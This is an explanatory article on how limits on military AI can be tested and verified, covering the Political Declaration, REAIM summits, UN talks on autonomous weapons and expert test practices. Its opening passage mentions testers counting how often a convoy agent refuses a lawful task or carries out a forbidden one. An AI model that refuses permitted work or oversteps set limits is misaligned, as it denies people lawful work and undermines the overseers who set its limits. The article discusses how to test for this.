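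Neither ruling settles who can check a limit once someone has set it. Testers can run the convoy agent many times and count how often it refuses a lawful task or carries out a forbidden one, using the same method whether the company or the government chose the limit. War on the Rocks describes several problems with leaving such choices to companies, but also argues that the Pentagon can't yet evaluate these models independently on the scale it needs. The company can test the model thoroughly before delivery but may be unable to see what a classified user does with it afterwards.

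### What other states can check

Foreign governments have less information about American systems than Congress does, and international commitments so far have given them little more. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. They promise legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training for users, and rigorous testing throughout a system's life. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it does not provide for inspections or require anyone to publish test results.

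The United States announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China signed.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules at the 2021 review conference. The United States proposed discussing a code of conduct instead, but few states supported it.

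At the next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. The experts working on it will recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes a campaigner who called the result "pushing the can down the road". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

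The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the Red Cross urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a UN committee in October. To ban unpredictable weapons, states would have to agree how often a munition may behave unexpectedly, under what conditions, and who would test it. Checking compliance is already difficult under the existing convention, since procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying it out.

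Experts who cannot bind their governments have been more specific. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices from nearly two years of unofficial talks among American, Chinese, Indian and European participants. The participants want states to test AI in conditions as close as possible to those of its intended use, repeat the hazard analysis before moving a system to a new setting, and identify possible catastrophic errors in their test plans, especially for strategic command systems. They recommend following the precautionary principle, nearly the opposite of "speed wins", until states have more experience.

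The experts also suggest common standards for investigating serious incidents. In July 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress has not yet enacted the bill.

The 22 practices include a request that states publish "aspects of their processes and approaches", but this does not extend to test results. Even this limited openness is useful, since governments can learn from each other's methods and ask awkward questions about what is missing. States can usually agree to it because describing a process, such as American lawyers' review of new weapons, gives an enemy very little help.

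Test data can help an enemy a great deal, sometimes even when it concerns safety. If a state published results showing that its detector never flags vehicles marked with a red cross, hospitals would be reassured, but an enemy willing to break the law could paint red crosses on its ammunition lorries. A detector's weak spots are often easy to exploit once known, whereas a missile's maker can reveal its range without making the missile easier to stop.

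Other states would also struggle to verify the data. Satellites can count missile silos, but a munition that waits for an operator's approval may look like one that doesn't. A state could show inspectors one version of the software and load another the next day. It could also publish only its best results, or exaggerate them to frighten rivals.

A state could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its test records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The code would reveal nothing about the weapon. If the weapon later struck a hospital, the state could open the records to an investigator, who could confirm that nobody had changed them since the test. The investigator would still have to judge whether the test had been any good, and the state could refuse to open the records.
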